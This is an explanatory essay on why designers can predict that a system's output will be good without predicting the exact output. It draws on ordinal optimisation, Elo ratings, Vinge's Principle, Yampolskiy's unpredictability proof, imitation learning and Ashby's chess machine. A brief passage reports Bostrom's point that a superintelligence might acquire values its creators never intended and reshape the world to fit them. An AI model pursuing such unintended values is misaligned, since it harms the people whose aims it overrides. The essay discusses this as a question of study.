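# Predicting a System's Exact Output and Predicting That Its Output Will Be Good

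## The two predictions a designer can make about a system

The designer of any system can try to predict two things about it. In an *exact prediction*, the designer says which output the system will give for a particular input, for example that a chess program will move its queen to d5 in a certain position. In a *quality prediction*, the designer says how good the output will be without specifying it, for example that the program will win, or that it will win nine games in ten. A designer can be very bad at exact predictions and still make very reliable quality predictions, which matters most for systems that give better answers than their designers can.

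Suppose an engineer looking for a good factory layout draws 100 at random from an enormous population of possible layouts, scores each in a simulation, and keeps the best. Before running the simulation, she cannot tell which layout she will keep, because each has the same 1% chance of being the best. But she can predict with about 99.4% confidence that it will be in the top 5% of the population. A single random layout misses the top 5% with probability 0.95, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If any of them is in the top 5%, the one she keeps is too, because it has the highest score.

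The calculation belongs to ordinal optimisation, a method for search problems in which there is "little hope" of finding the very best solution (Chin, 2019) and the engineer settles for a high probability of an acceptable one. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, work with 1,000 draws. The chance that all of them miss the top 5% is about 5 in 10²³, but the chance of naming the winner beforehand drops from 1% to 0.1%. The extra draws therefore make the quality prediction more reliable and the exact prediction less so. The search needs few draws because the target is modest. Landing in the top 0.005% with the same 99.4% confidence would take about 100,000.

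The 99.4% figure assumes that the engineer can draw uniformly, so that every layout in the population is equally likely to turn up. Lau and Ho concede that this may fail for some problems. The figure also assumes that the scores are accurate. If the simulation is noisy, the top scorer may well not be the best layout in the sample, so Lau and Ho have the engineer keep a batch of high scorers instead of one. Even when both assumptions hold, being in the top 5% doesn't guarantee good performance, because if nearly every layout in the population is dreadful, the top 5% may be dreadful too. The best designs may also be missed. In a space of 10¹⁰ designs, 10⁸ are better than one at the edge of the top 1%.

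"In the top 5%" is a *criterion*, a stated standard that sorts outputs into good and bad, or ranks them. Winning the game is a criterion for a chess program, and being a valid proof is one for a program that writes mathematics. A quality prediction always needs a criterion, and a looser one makes the engineer's prediction more likely to be right. Lau and Ho compare the usual demand, that the chosen design be the true optimum, to "hitting one speeding bullet with another".

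The engineer's search gives one output, but most systems have to handle many situations. A *policy* is a rule that gives an output for every situation. The number of possible policies is the number of available actions raised to the power of the number of situations, so even a small machine with three actions and 50 situations has 3⁵⁰ possible policies, or about 7 × 10²³. A programmer can write a policy in a page of code without being able to list its output for every situation, and she would need that list to predict the whole policy exactly.

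### The drive to the airport and the game against Kasparov

People often predict that a system's output will be good without using a formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, gives an example in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the streets, so he can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, let alone predict the whole route. But before he gets into the car he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town and took an entirely different series of turns.

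In the other example, Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster whom Yudkowsky names "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can only guess that either man will make the best move Yudkowsky can see. His guess in any given position is therefore the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is about the outcome, not the moves. He predicts that the final position will belong to the huge class of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against this prediction.

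A passenger who can predict that he will reach the airport, but not which junctions he will pass through on the way, has an unusual sort of knowledge. Compare a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute. We can predict that it will show heads after 100 minutes without picturing each turn, because 100 is even. But we can use the same rule to predict the face after 37 minutes, or any other number, so we know the intermediate steps as well as the outcome.

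To make his forecast, the passenger has to know his friend's aim, which is to get him to his flight. He also has to believe that the friend has enough skill at planning a route, and that this skill fits the surroundings because the friend knows this particular city. The forecast is unsupported if any of these is missing. A friend who would like him to stay another week may drive him to the lake, and an excellent navigator who arrived in town yesterday may get lost. The engineer with her 100 layouts relies on the same three kinds of knowledge. The aim is her rule of keeping the top-scoring layout, the skill is the number of draws, and the fit comes from uniform sampling and accurate simulation.

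Yudkowsky's two stories are imaginary, so they aren't evidence of how often such forecasts come true. Real forecasts can fail, since cars break down and Kasparov lost games. The stories are useful because they show what a forecaster has to find out, which is little compared with a street map or a complete theory of chess.

### Why an output can be unpredictable

An output can be unpredictable because chance or chaos produces it, because the predictor lacks information, or because the predictor has all the information but cannot do the computation. The output can be good or bad in any of these cases, so unpredictable moves are not a sign of skill.

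AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, illustrates chaos with a pinball bouncing among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next. Any error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹² to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. More thought does not help, because the geometry is simple and the uncertainty comes from the starting measurement. Better instruments help only a little, since predicting each further bounce requires another fivefold gain in precision. A good outcome, such as the ball returning safely to the flippers, may have been as unpredictable 12 bounces earlier as a bad one, such as the ball dropping out of play. Professional players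 score mostly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board and sending it up ramps where they can predict its path.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes missing information from missing computation using a computer whose program the observer already knows. If the input is a coin toss that the observer did not see, and the program displays how the coin fell, the observer can assign heads a probability of no more than 50%. The observer could improve on that prediction by looking at the coin, but not by thinking harder. A faulty machine that always displays the opposite face would be exactly as unpredictable as the working one, even though its output would always be wrong.

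In the other version there is no hidden input. The computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer knows this but hasn't done the calculation. The observer could resolve the uncertainty by calculating, without any further observation. Suppose that one program prints the digit itself, and that another prints the 87,654th digit by mistake. To someone who has computed neither digit, each program has about a 10% probability of printing a 7. But the correct program is certain to print the right digit, while the faulty one will do so only if the two digits match, which has a probability of about 10%. Exactly one output meets the criterion, and the observer can be sure that the correct program will print it without knowing which digit it is.

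Real cases combine a lack of information with a lack of computation. The airport passenger mostly lacks information that a map would provide. A weak player who faces Kasparov sees the whole board and knows the rules, so he mostly lacks computation. He must lack something, because if he could predict all of Kasparov's moves, he could copy them and play as well. To predict every move, he would also have to foresee Kasparov's oversights, which Yudkowsky, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), treats as a problem of psychology more than of chess. A designer who wrote the program and can read every line of it mostly lacks computation.

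### Probabilities for facts that are already settled

Standard probability theory does not allow a probability of 10% for a claim about a digit of pi. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, and in the logician's sense "1 + 1 = 2" implies every truth of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner who followed the theory exactly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

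*Logical omniscience* is the idealised ability, which nobody has, to know at once every consequence of what one already knows. A designer who had it would know an ordinary deterministic program's output for every input as soon as she finished writing the program, and she could judge the quality of each output by applying her criterion for good output. For such programs, the gap between the two predictions exists only because designers lack this ability. The general term for this limitation in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is logical uncertainty, and the paper gives the example of an agent who is certain which mathematical description fits her universe but uncertain about most of what follows from it. A programmer looking at her own source code is in much the same position.

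A limited reasoner can sensibly set a claim's probability to the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives about 10% for the claim that a remote digit of pi is 7. Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that learns to do this. It also learns facts about outputs it has not computed. If a program only ever produces numbers within a certain range, the algorithm learns to predict that the next one will be in that range too, often long before it could run the program and check. This is very close to a quality prediction. However, the algorithm is hugely inefficient, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Its inventors call it "ultimately impractical".

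Probabilities from any method need testing, and the usual test is *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. If events she gives a 30% chance happen 80% of the time, her probabilities are unreliable.

But calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a chess position with 37 legal moves, a forecaster can give each move a probability of 1/37. The opponent plays exactly one of them, so moves given a probability of 1/37 happen 1/37 of the time, and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about chess. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One person gives 90% to each answer and gets one wrong, while another gives 80% to each and gets two wrong.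 Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first discriminates better.

A weak player's forecasts about Kasparov can therefore all be well calibrated but differ greatly in how informative they are. The weak player can be close to certain of the result, but he can predict only a little about the moves. He can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it. He has less reason to be confident that Kasparov will not leave his queen open to capture, because that might be a sacrifice whose purpose the weak player hasn't seen.

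### The Elo formula

How close to certain is something chess players can calculate. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, from a system that Arpad Elo devised and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99.

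Berg (2020) explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that an expected score is not a chance of winning, because games can be drawn. A player might score 91 points from 100 games with 91 wins and nine losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula doesn't include the moves played. After a game, the federation compares the player's actual score with the expected one and adjusts the rating by a multiple of the difference, so the whole system is based on results.

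The Elo formula is fairly well calibrated. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared its forecasts with the results of 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. Favourites who were exactly 400 points ahead scored 88.2% over 836 games, a little below the 91% the formula predicts, and those 700 to 900 points ahead typically scored 98 to 100%. Favourites in closer pairings also tended to score somewhat less than predicted, and Sonas found that shrinking every rating difference by a sixth made the forecasts match the results. Berg, using about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2,000, found that White scores about 0.04 points a game more than the formula predicts, equivalent to about 35 rating points.

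Berg found the opposite error among chess engines rated above 2,900, where heavy favourites did better than the formula predicts. A correction that suits one population of players can therefore make forecasts worse for another. The formula also cannot be applied to a program that has never played, because it has no rating.

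## Why a designer who is outperformed cannot have predicted every output

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. The engineers who designed it played nowhere near that well, and it follows from this that they could not have named all of its moves in advance. The argument works by copying:

1. Suppose that a designer can say, in every position Deep Blue will face, which move it will make.
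2. She can then sit down in its place and make each of those moves herself.
3. If she makes the same moves against the same opposition, she gets the same results.
4. So she plays chess as well as Deep Blue does.
5. But she doesn't, so there must be at least one position in which she cannot name the move.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on artificial intelligence, uses this argument to support the claim that a person usually cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain. The entry adds that the domain must be too complicated for perfect play and that the designer must make her predictions "without machine aid".

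The principle implies that a designer of a more capable system, whether a person or a program designing its own successor, has to approve the design without knowing the system's exact outputs. Any argument for the design must therefore support the prediction that the outputs will be good, whatever they are.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the designer has the same information when she plays as when she predicts, that she works under the same time limit as the system, that she is free to act on her predictions, and that the system really outperforms her. Removing each assumption in turn is the easiest way to see what it contributes.

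Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, and two perfect players always draw, so no program can outscore its designer against opponents who play perfectly. She may then be able to predict its every move, provided she knows how it chooses between equally good ones. If it chooses at random, she can't, but this has nothing to do with how well it plays. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion entry, makes an exception for domains like this, which are very simple and closed to outside surprises.

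In a comment on Arbital's entry on the principle, a reader asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its whole program with pencil and paper. In principle, we could. If a program examines 100 million positions a second and the designer takes a minute over each, she needs about 190 years to reproduce one second of the program's search. She would then know the move, but she could also play it, so in a game without a clock she would be as good as the program. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that she cannot name every move in the time the program takes.

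The same reader doubts that Deep Blue is more intelligent than people, since it may only be faster. The copying argument works either way. In a game with three minutes a side, a program that reproduced the designer's own chess thinking, step for step, at 1,000 times the speed could do the equivalent of 50 hours of her thinking, and it would beat her easily. She couldn't name all its moves within her three minutes, because then she would play just as well. Given 50 hours, she could name every one, because they are the moves she would choose herself. So if her job is to check the decisions of a system that wins only by speed, she can review them afterward, given enough time, but she can't keep up with them as they happen.

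A designer in a hurry could instead run a second copy of the program. She gives the copy each position a moment before the original gets it, and reads off the move. If both copies have the same thinking time and use the same random numbers, she will be right every time. However, with the copy beside her she would also *play* as well as the original, so the system no longer outperforms her. Arbital's phrase "without machine aid" rules this case out. The copy also helps less than it seems to. It gives her a move only by doing the work of finding it, and only for a position she already has, so she still has no list of what the program would do in all the positions it might meet. (Whether some shorter calculation could replace running the program is a question for computer science.)

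A person can predict a system's every output and still perform worse than it does if her predictions rely on information she lacks when she does the task herself. Suppose that the program displays its candidate moves as it computes, and that an engineer who watches the display can name the final choice every time. When she plays without the display, she is an ordinary player again. The argument still holds in the opposite case, where the system has information that the predictor never gets. The passenger on the way to the airport cannot name all of his friend's turns, and if he could, he could drive the route himself.

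Freedom to act is the assumption that fails most often in ordinary engineering. A programmer who types in a welding robot's path can say to a fraction of a millimetre where the torch will be at any moment, yet the robot welds far better than she does by hand because her hand is less steady. The copying argument therefore applies only where the system's advantage lies in *choosing* the output. Chess is such a case, since anyone who knows Deep Blue's move can play it. So is mathematics, since anyone who knows every line of a proof can write it down.

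### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a formal-looking proof by contradiction. It defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, Yampolskiy argues, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

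This argument proves less than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions. That is true if each person misses at least one action, so someone who foresaw 999 decisions out of 1,000 would not be a counterexample. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict better than chance. About real systems, he says only that the developers of Deep Blue, the quiz-playing program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide "for every turn".

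In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) grade Yampolskiy's proof as less than rigorous because it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They add that it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use, and they ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

The proof steps from "makes the same decisions" to "is as smart" without defining "smarter", and whether that step is sound depends on the definition. The designer with a second copy of the program makes the same decisions as the program, but few people would say that she is as smart as it is. If "smarter" means "scores higher under stated conditions", the step is sound, and the conditions are the assumptions about information, time and freedom to act. If it means something about how the mind works inside, the proof needs another premise.

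A system can also be unpredictable without outperforming its designer, since a faulty program can be just as hard to predict as a correct one. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about an AI that searches possibilities people find difficult to handle. Its strategies might surprise us even if it were less competent overall than a human.

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support the conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". A designer might be unable to name many of a system's outputs and still know that all of them are safe, just as someone can know that every decimal digit of pi is between 0 and 9 without being able to name most of them. To rule that out, Yampolskiy would need a separate argument that nobody can prove a program's outputs are safe before it runs.

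### How many moves the designer must miss

When there is a score, the copying argument can be used to show more than that the designer made at least one wrong prediction. Let the final score of a game lie between 0 and 1, as in chess, and let the system make H moves in a game. The designer predicts each move before the system makes it, and she is wrong with probability e.

Now picture two games against the same opponent, who answers the same moves in the same way. The system plays one of them, and in the other the designer plays her predictions. As long as she predicts correctly, the two boards stay identical, and they part only at her first mistake. The probability of at least one mistake in H moves is no more than H × e, because the chance that any of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. If she makes no mistake, she gets the system's score. If she makes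 one, she may lose as much as a whole point by it. Averaged over many games, then,

system's score − designer's score ≤ H × e

and therefore

e ≥ (system's score − designer's score) / H

Strictly, the designer's score in this formula is the score she gets by playing her predictions. She can always choose to play them, so if her best score by any method is 0.05, playing them gets her no more than that. We can therefore use her ordinary score in the formula.

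Suppose the system makes 40 moves in a game and scores 0.95 on average, while the designer scores 0.05 against the same opposition. By the Elo formula, this is a difference of about 1,020 rating points. The gap in score is 0.90, so e is at least 0.90/40, or 2.25%, which means the designer mispredicts at least 0.9 moves per game on average.

This requirement is very weak, since it would let the designer predict 97.75% of the moves of a system that far outperforms her. This extreme case is possible if she makes one mistake in each of nine games out of ten, turning a win into a loss each time, and none in the tenth. If her mistakes were independent and equally likely at every move, many would fall in games that an earlier mistake had already lost. She would then need an error rate of at least 5.6%, or about 2.2 mistakes a game, to do as badly.

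The gap in score can't exceed 1, so the formula never proves more than one missed move a game, however much stronger the system is. A smaller gap proves less. If the system scores 0.55 and the designer 0.45, she need only miss one move in every ten games.

The number of separate outputs matters more. When a system answers exam questions, each answer is a single output that is either right or wrong, so H is 1. If the system gets 90% right and the designer gets 60%, she must mispredict at least 30% of the answers. In a long game, the necessary mispredictions can be a much smaller share of the outputs because they are spread over many moves.

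All of these figures are minimums. A designer may miss far more moves than the formula requires, partly because many of the moves she wrongly predicts are as good as the ones the system plays. If she expects the system to castle now and bring out its rook next, and it does the same two things in the other order, she has missed two moves, though her order may have been just as good. So a high error rate is not evidence of a large gap in skill. The number of moves people actually miss has to be measured from the records of chess and Go.

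### Programs that learn by copying experts

Engineers build programs that do just what the designer in this argument does. In *imitation learning*, a program studies a record of an expert's actions, learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation, and then acts on its predictions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how far such a program can fall behind its expert, and tested two improved training methods on a 3D racing game and on *Mario Bros.*

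Their setting differs from chess in one respect. A chess game has one score, at the end, while a racing program can run up a cost at every moment, for instance by being off the track. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the earlier result as follows. If the cost at each of T steps lies between 0 and 1, and the program mispredicts the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, then

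program's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of opportunities for a mistake, like H in the chess formula. The other appears because a mistake can hurt the program's performance for the rest of the run. A car that leaves the track early may never get back on it, since the expert never left the track and so never demonstrated how to return.

With 40 steps and an error rate of 2.25%, the bound on the program's extra loss is 40² × 0.0225, or 36. The most the program could lose is 40, one for each step, a ceiling that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes in its version of the bound. 36 is nine-tenths of 40, just as 0.9 of a point is nine-tenths of the one point at stake in a chess game. The bound squares the number of steps only because the total at stake also grows with the length of the run.

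The worst case does occur. Ross and colleagues describe an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each output in a sequence from the one before it. The program always sees the correct previous output in training but sees its own when it runs alone, so a slip makes the following outputs wrong too, until another slip happens to correct them. At an error rate of 2.25% per step, a sequence of 40 would contain 0.9 mistakes on average if slips did not affect later outputs, but Kääriäinen's formula gives about 11.

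Mistakes are often less damaging than this, which strengthens the argument about the designer. Ross and colleagues prove another version of the bound for cases in which a single wrong action lowers the total score by at most u if the expert takes over again afterwards. The program then falls behind by no more than u × T × ε. Suppose that no single wrong move in our 40-move game loses the designer more than 0.1 of a point if the system takes over after it. To fall 0.9 behind, she has to make at least nine wrong predictions a game, which is 22.5% of the moves. In this version, ε is her error rate in the positions she reaches by playing her own predictions, not in those from the system's games. The condition suits a player whose position slowly gets worse, but not one who may leave her queen open to capture.

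### Popper, MacIntyre and Vinge

The idea behind the copying argument predates chess computers that could beat their makers. Karl Popper used a form of it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against philosophers who claimed to have found the laws of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history as a whole. He still allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

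Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrated Popper's point with a story set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, and the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel he has already invented it, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years.

MacIntyre's story compares what people know now with what they will know later, and it has no superior player for the man to copy. To predict an invention exactly, he must already have the later knowledge. He could have predicted without contradiction that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, because that describes what the device would do without specifying the device. He would still have needed evidence for this prediction, and ten years would have been much too short a time frame in the Stone Age.

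Vinge's Principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who ran into the problem while writing fiction. He had written a story called *Bookworm, Run!*, about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. He never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar, and Arbital quotes him as saying that the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

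A novelist has to write a character's actual words and plans, so she has to supply exact outputs. If she could supply everything a far cleverer person would think of, she would be that clever herself. But Campbell's "neither can anyone else" goes too far, because the argument's assumptions about time and information don't hold for novelists. An author can spend a month on a remark that her detective makes in a second. She can also invent the solution first and build the mystery around it. If the character's plan is one she couldn't devise in any amount of time, she can only report that it worked, without explaining how.

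Vinge later extended the difficulty from one story to the whole future. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" and that their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable.

### What Bostrom and Nielsen expected to stay predictable

"Unknowable" is a much stronger claim than the copying argument can support, and several of Vinge's readers objected to it. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he wanted closer criticism of the idea than it got in wide-ranging conversations. Yampolskiy quotes two of the comments at length.

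The philosopher Nick Bostrom was "not at all sure" that the future after superintelligence would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested a way to predict much more. People will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, so they can influence what the superintelligences value. An agent with enough power will make the world fit its values. So if we can list the values its creators are likely to choose, we have a short list of the states the world might end up in.

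This is the passenger's reasoning about his friend on a larger scale, and it also fails if the forecaster is wrong about the aim. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values its creators never intended. He also conceded that knowing those values may not be enough. Someone sure that the world would come to contain as much pleasure as possible might still be unable to work out what that world would look like.

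The other comment is by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who called it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world that AI dominates. He agreed that his predictions would be less reliable than before, but said he could at least exclude some possibilities, starting with those that the laws of physics forbid. For example, faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible for any agent, however intelligent. He gave a similar example from computer science, a problem that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently.

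Nielsen's exclusions are more secure than Bostrom's forecasts because they don't depend on what the agent wants. They are also less informative. A forecaster can use the rules of chess to exclude every illegal move by Deep Blue, but in a position with 37 legal moves, all 37 remain possible.

The copying argument does not conflict with either man's predictions, because neither man predicted a move that someone could copy. A person could be certain that colonists will spread outwards at half the speed of light without any idea how to build their ships. The argument rules out a forecast only if someone who acted on it would perform as well as the system.

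Vinge (1998) made a milder claim in his reply, *Singularity*, than in his essay. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Progress can be hard to understand in that way and still go in a direction that people foresaw.

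## How a good output can be expected when the output is unknown

A search with a test is the simplest system whose designer can expect a good output without knowing what it will be. The program generates candidates one at a time, tests each, and prints the first that passes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing gives the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can count up from 51, which fails because 5 + 1 = 6 and 6² = 36. The next 29 numbers also fail, and then 81 passes because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81.

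A programmer who hasn't worked out the answer cannot say which number the program will print, but she knows it will have the right property, because the program prints only numbers that pass the test. That prediction depends only on whether she wrote the test correctly. She needs other evidence to predict that the program will print anything, since the range might contain no number with that property, or the search might take too long to reach one. Search time hardly matters with 149 candidates, but it may be the only obstacle with 10¹⁰⁰.

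### Meno's paradox

An argument in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, quoted by Petrie (1981) in *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning*, implies that a search like this is impossible. According to the argument, a man can't enquire about what he knows, because he has no need to, or about what he doesn't know, because he has no idea what to look for and wouldn't recognise it if he came across it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi revived the Meno paradox in the 1960s. In his version, as given in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Bradie, 1974), searching for a solution is absurd because someone who knows what he is looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who doesn't know can't expect to find it. Scientists do find things, so Polanyi concluded that they must rely on tacit knowledge, which they have but cannot put into words. Bradie thought the paradox could be defeated without such knowledge, and he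 gave an example.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, agreed with Bradie but thought the example needed explaining. In *Discussion: The Meno Paradox* (1976), he sought to explain in general when Polanyi's premise is false. He argued that a searcher needs a way to test candidates but doesn't need a way to find the right one. "Knowing what you are looking for" can mean either ability, and the paradox works only if we treat them as the same.

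A person can know exactly what would count as success without knowing any output that would succeed. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who suspects that it is false can look for an exception, testing each even number by checking whether any two primes add up to it. The number 100 is not an exception, because it is 3 + 97. Nobody has ever found an exception, and there may be none.

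Simon had once made a discovery this way himself, which he recalls in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987). About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth exactly twice, and a twelfth exactly three times. He noticed that 1/(i × (i + 1)) gives these fractions when i is 1, 2 and 3, and he wanted a function that would produce them and could arise from a random process. He found it, the Beta function, by searching a published table of integrals for one with the right ratios. He could not have named the function beforehand, but he could check each entry in the table against the fractions.

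Simon also describes finding things with no test in mind. A walker picking wildflowers sees something yellow shining in the rocks and finds gold. Something about shiny yellow objects must draw her attention, but she had no criterion for gold when she set out. Nobody could have made a quality prediction about her walk that mentioned gold. A designer who relies on a test is more limited, because she can predict only that the output will pass it.

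In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described problem-solving as generating possible solutions until one passes the test that defines the problem. The test doesn't determine which candidates to try first. They saw a system's intelligence in how it orders the candidates, since a system with limited resources does better if it is likely to generate actual solutions early. A poor order makes the program slower without making its answer worse. If testing a candidate takes little computation, the designer can rely on the answer even when she doesn't know how the program came to try it.

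### Lovelace's remark and Turing's two answers

The best-known argument that a program can't do better than its author comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

On one reading, this means that everything the engine does follows from its instructions. That is true of any deterministic program that takes no further input, even one that can beat its author at chess. On another reading, the engine can achieve only what its programmer already knows how to achieve. Turing's little search is a counterexample, because the programmer knows how to order a test of each number in turn but doesn't have to know about 81.

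Turing's first answer was that machines often surprised him, though he admitted this was mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He argued that anyone who thought such surprises didn't count was in effect assuming logical omniscience. His argument is sound as far as it goes, but his surprise doesn't show whether the outputs were good.

Later in the same paper, Turing gave what Delacroix (2021) calls a rather different answer, based on learning machines. He suggested building something like a child's mind and training it with rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. The teacher must know which behaviour to reward, but can train the pupil without knowing how it produces that behaviour.

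Delacroix distinguishes the learning that makes a system creative from the learning that merely lets it operate on its own, and thinks Turing missed a chance to explore the difference. This difference may matter a good deal for whether a machine can be original, but it matters less for predicting that its output will be good, which requires only that the system keep meeting a criterion someone else has set.

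### Ashby's amplifier

*To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, which *Scientific American* first published in February 1950 and later reprinted under this title, says that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer" under some circumstances. It adds that a designer annoyed by this could easily weaken the machine's play.

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, proposed a machine that would generate rules of play at random, try them in games, and keep the ones that won. To build it, the designer must be able to recognise a win, which a beginner can do.

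Ashby gave a fuller argument a few years later in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He thought ideas are easy to produce. A child might doodle the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. Ashby calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, the molecules in one cubic centimetre spell out the same equation more than 100,000 times a second. We don't credit the air with mathematics, because it spells out false equations just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, she writes fewer equations than before, because she has learned to select the true ones.

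He then considered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. He compared this to a medieval engineer, familiar with pulleys, saying that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. In the same way, a designer's small act of selection can set off a larger one. Suppose a man decides which of two plumbers to telephone, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, because 2^15.6 is about 50,000.

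This shows that one choice can bring about a bigger one, but the man could have looked up the number himself. To outdo the designer, a machine has to make a selection that he couldn't make in the time he has. The homeostat, which Ashby had built, came closer to this. It has four interacting units, each of which moves a needle. When the needles leave their central positions, the machine changes its own internal settings until they return and stay there. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without foreseeing which would work. But he could predict that the needles would be central wherever the machine settled, because it kept changing its settings until they were.

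Again, Ashby could say this only of a machine that does settle, and he saw that time was the main difficulty. Suppose that an answer has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible values. A machine that has to test whole answers faces 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to get through at any conceivable speed. If it can test each part separately, it has only 100,000 tests to make, and at one a second it finishes in a little over a day. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would divide in a similar way, but he conceded that nobody had studied the question adequately. He also observed that chess does not divide well, because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position.

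### Bigelow and Wiesner's objections

Ashby presented his chess machine at a cybernetics conference in New York in March 1952. Two engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well as a random one.

They were right that a random number contains no information about chess. The machine learns by playing a game with one of its rules and recording the result, but a win or a loss provides at most one bit. Picking out one rule from 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the machine needs at least 16 games, and 16 would be enough only if each game ruled out half of the remaining rules. If it has to try the rules one at a time and only one is good, it will need about 25,000 games on average.

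The editor's introduction to Ashby's papers concludes from this that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. Bigelow and Wiesner could have accepted this conclusion. However, a chess program that learns only by playing against a copy of itself receives no information from outside. Every result follows from the rules of chess, the program and its random numbers, so a logically omniscient designer who knew all three would learn nothing from the games. A real designer does learn from them, because the machine has done calculations that she has not.

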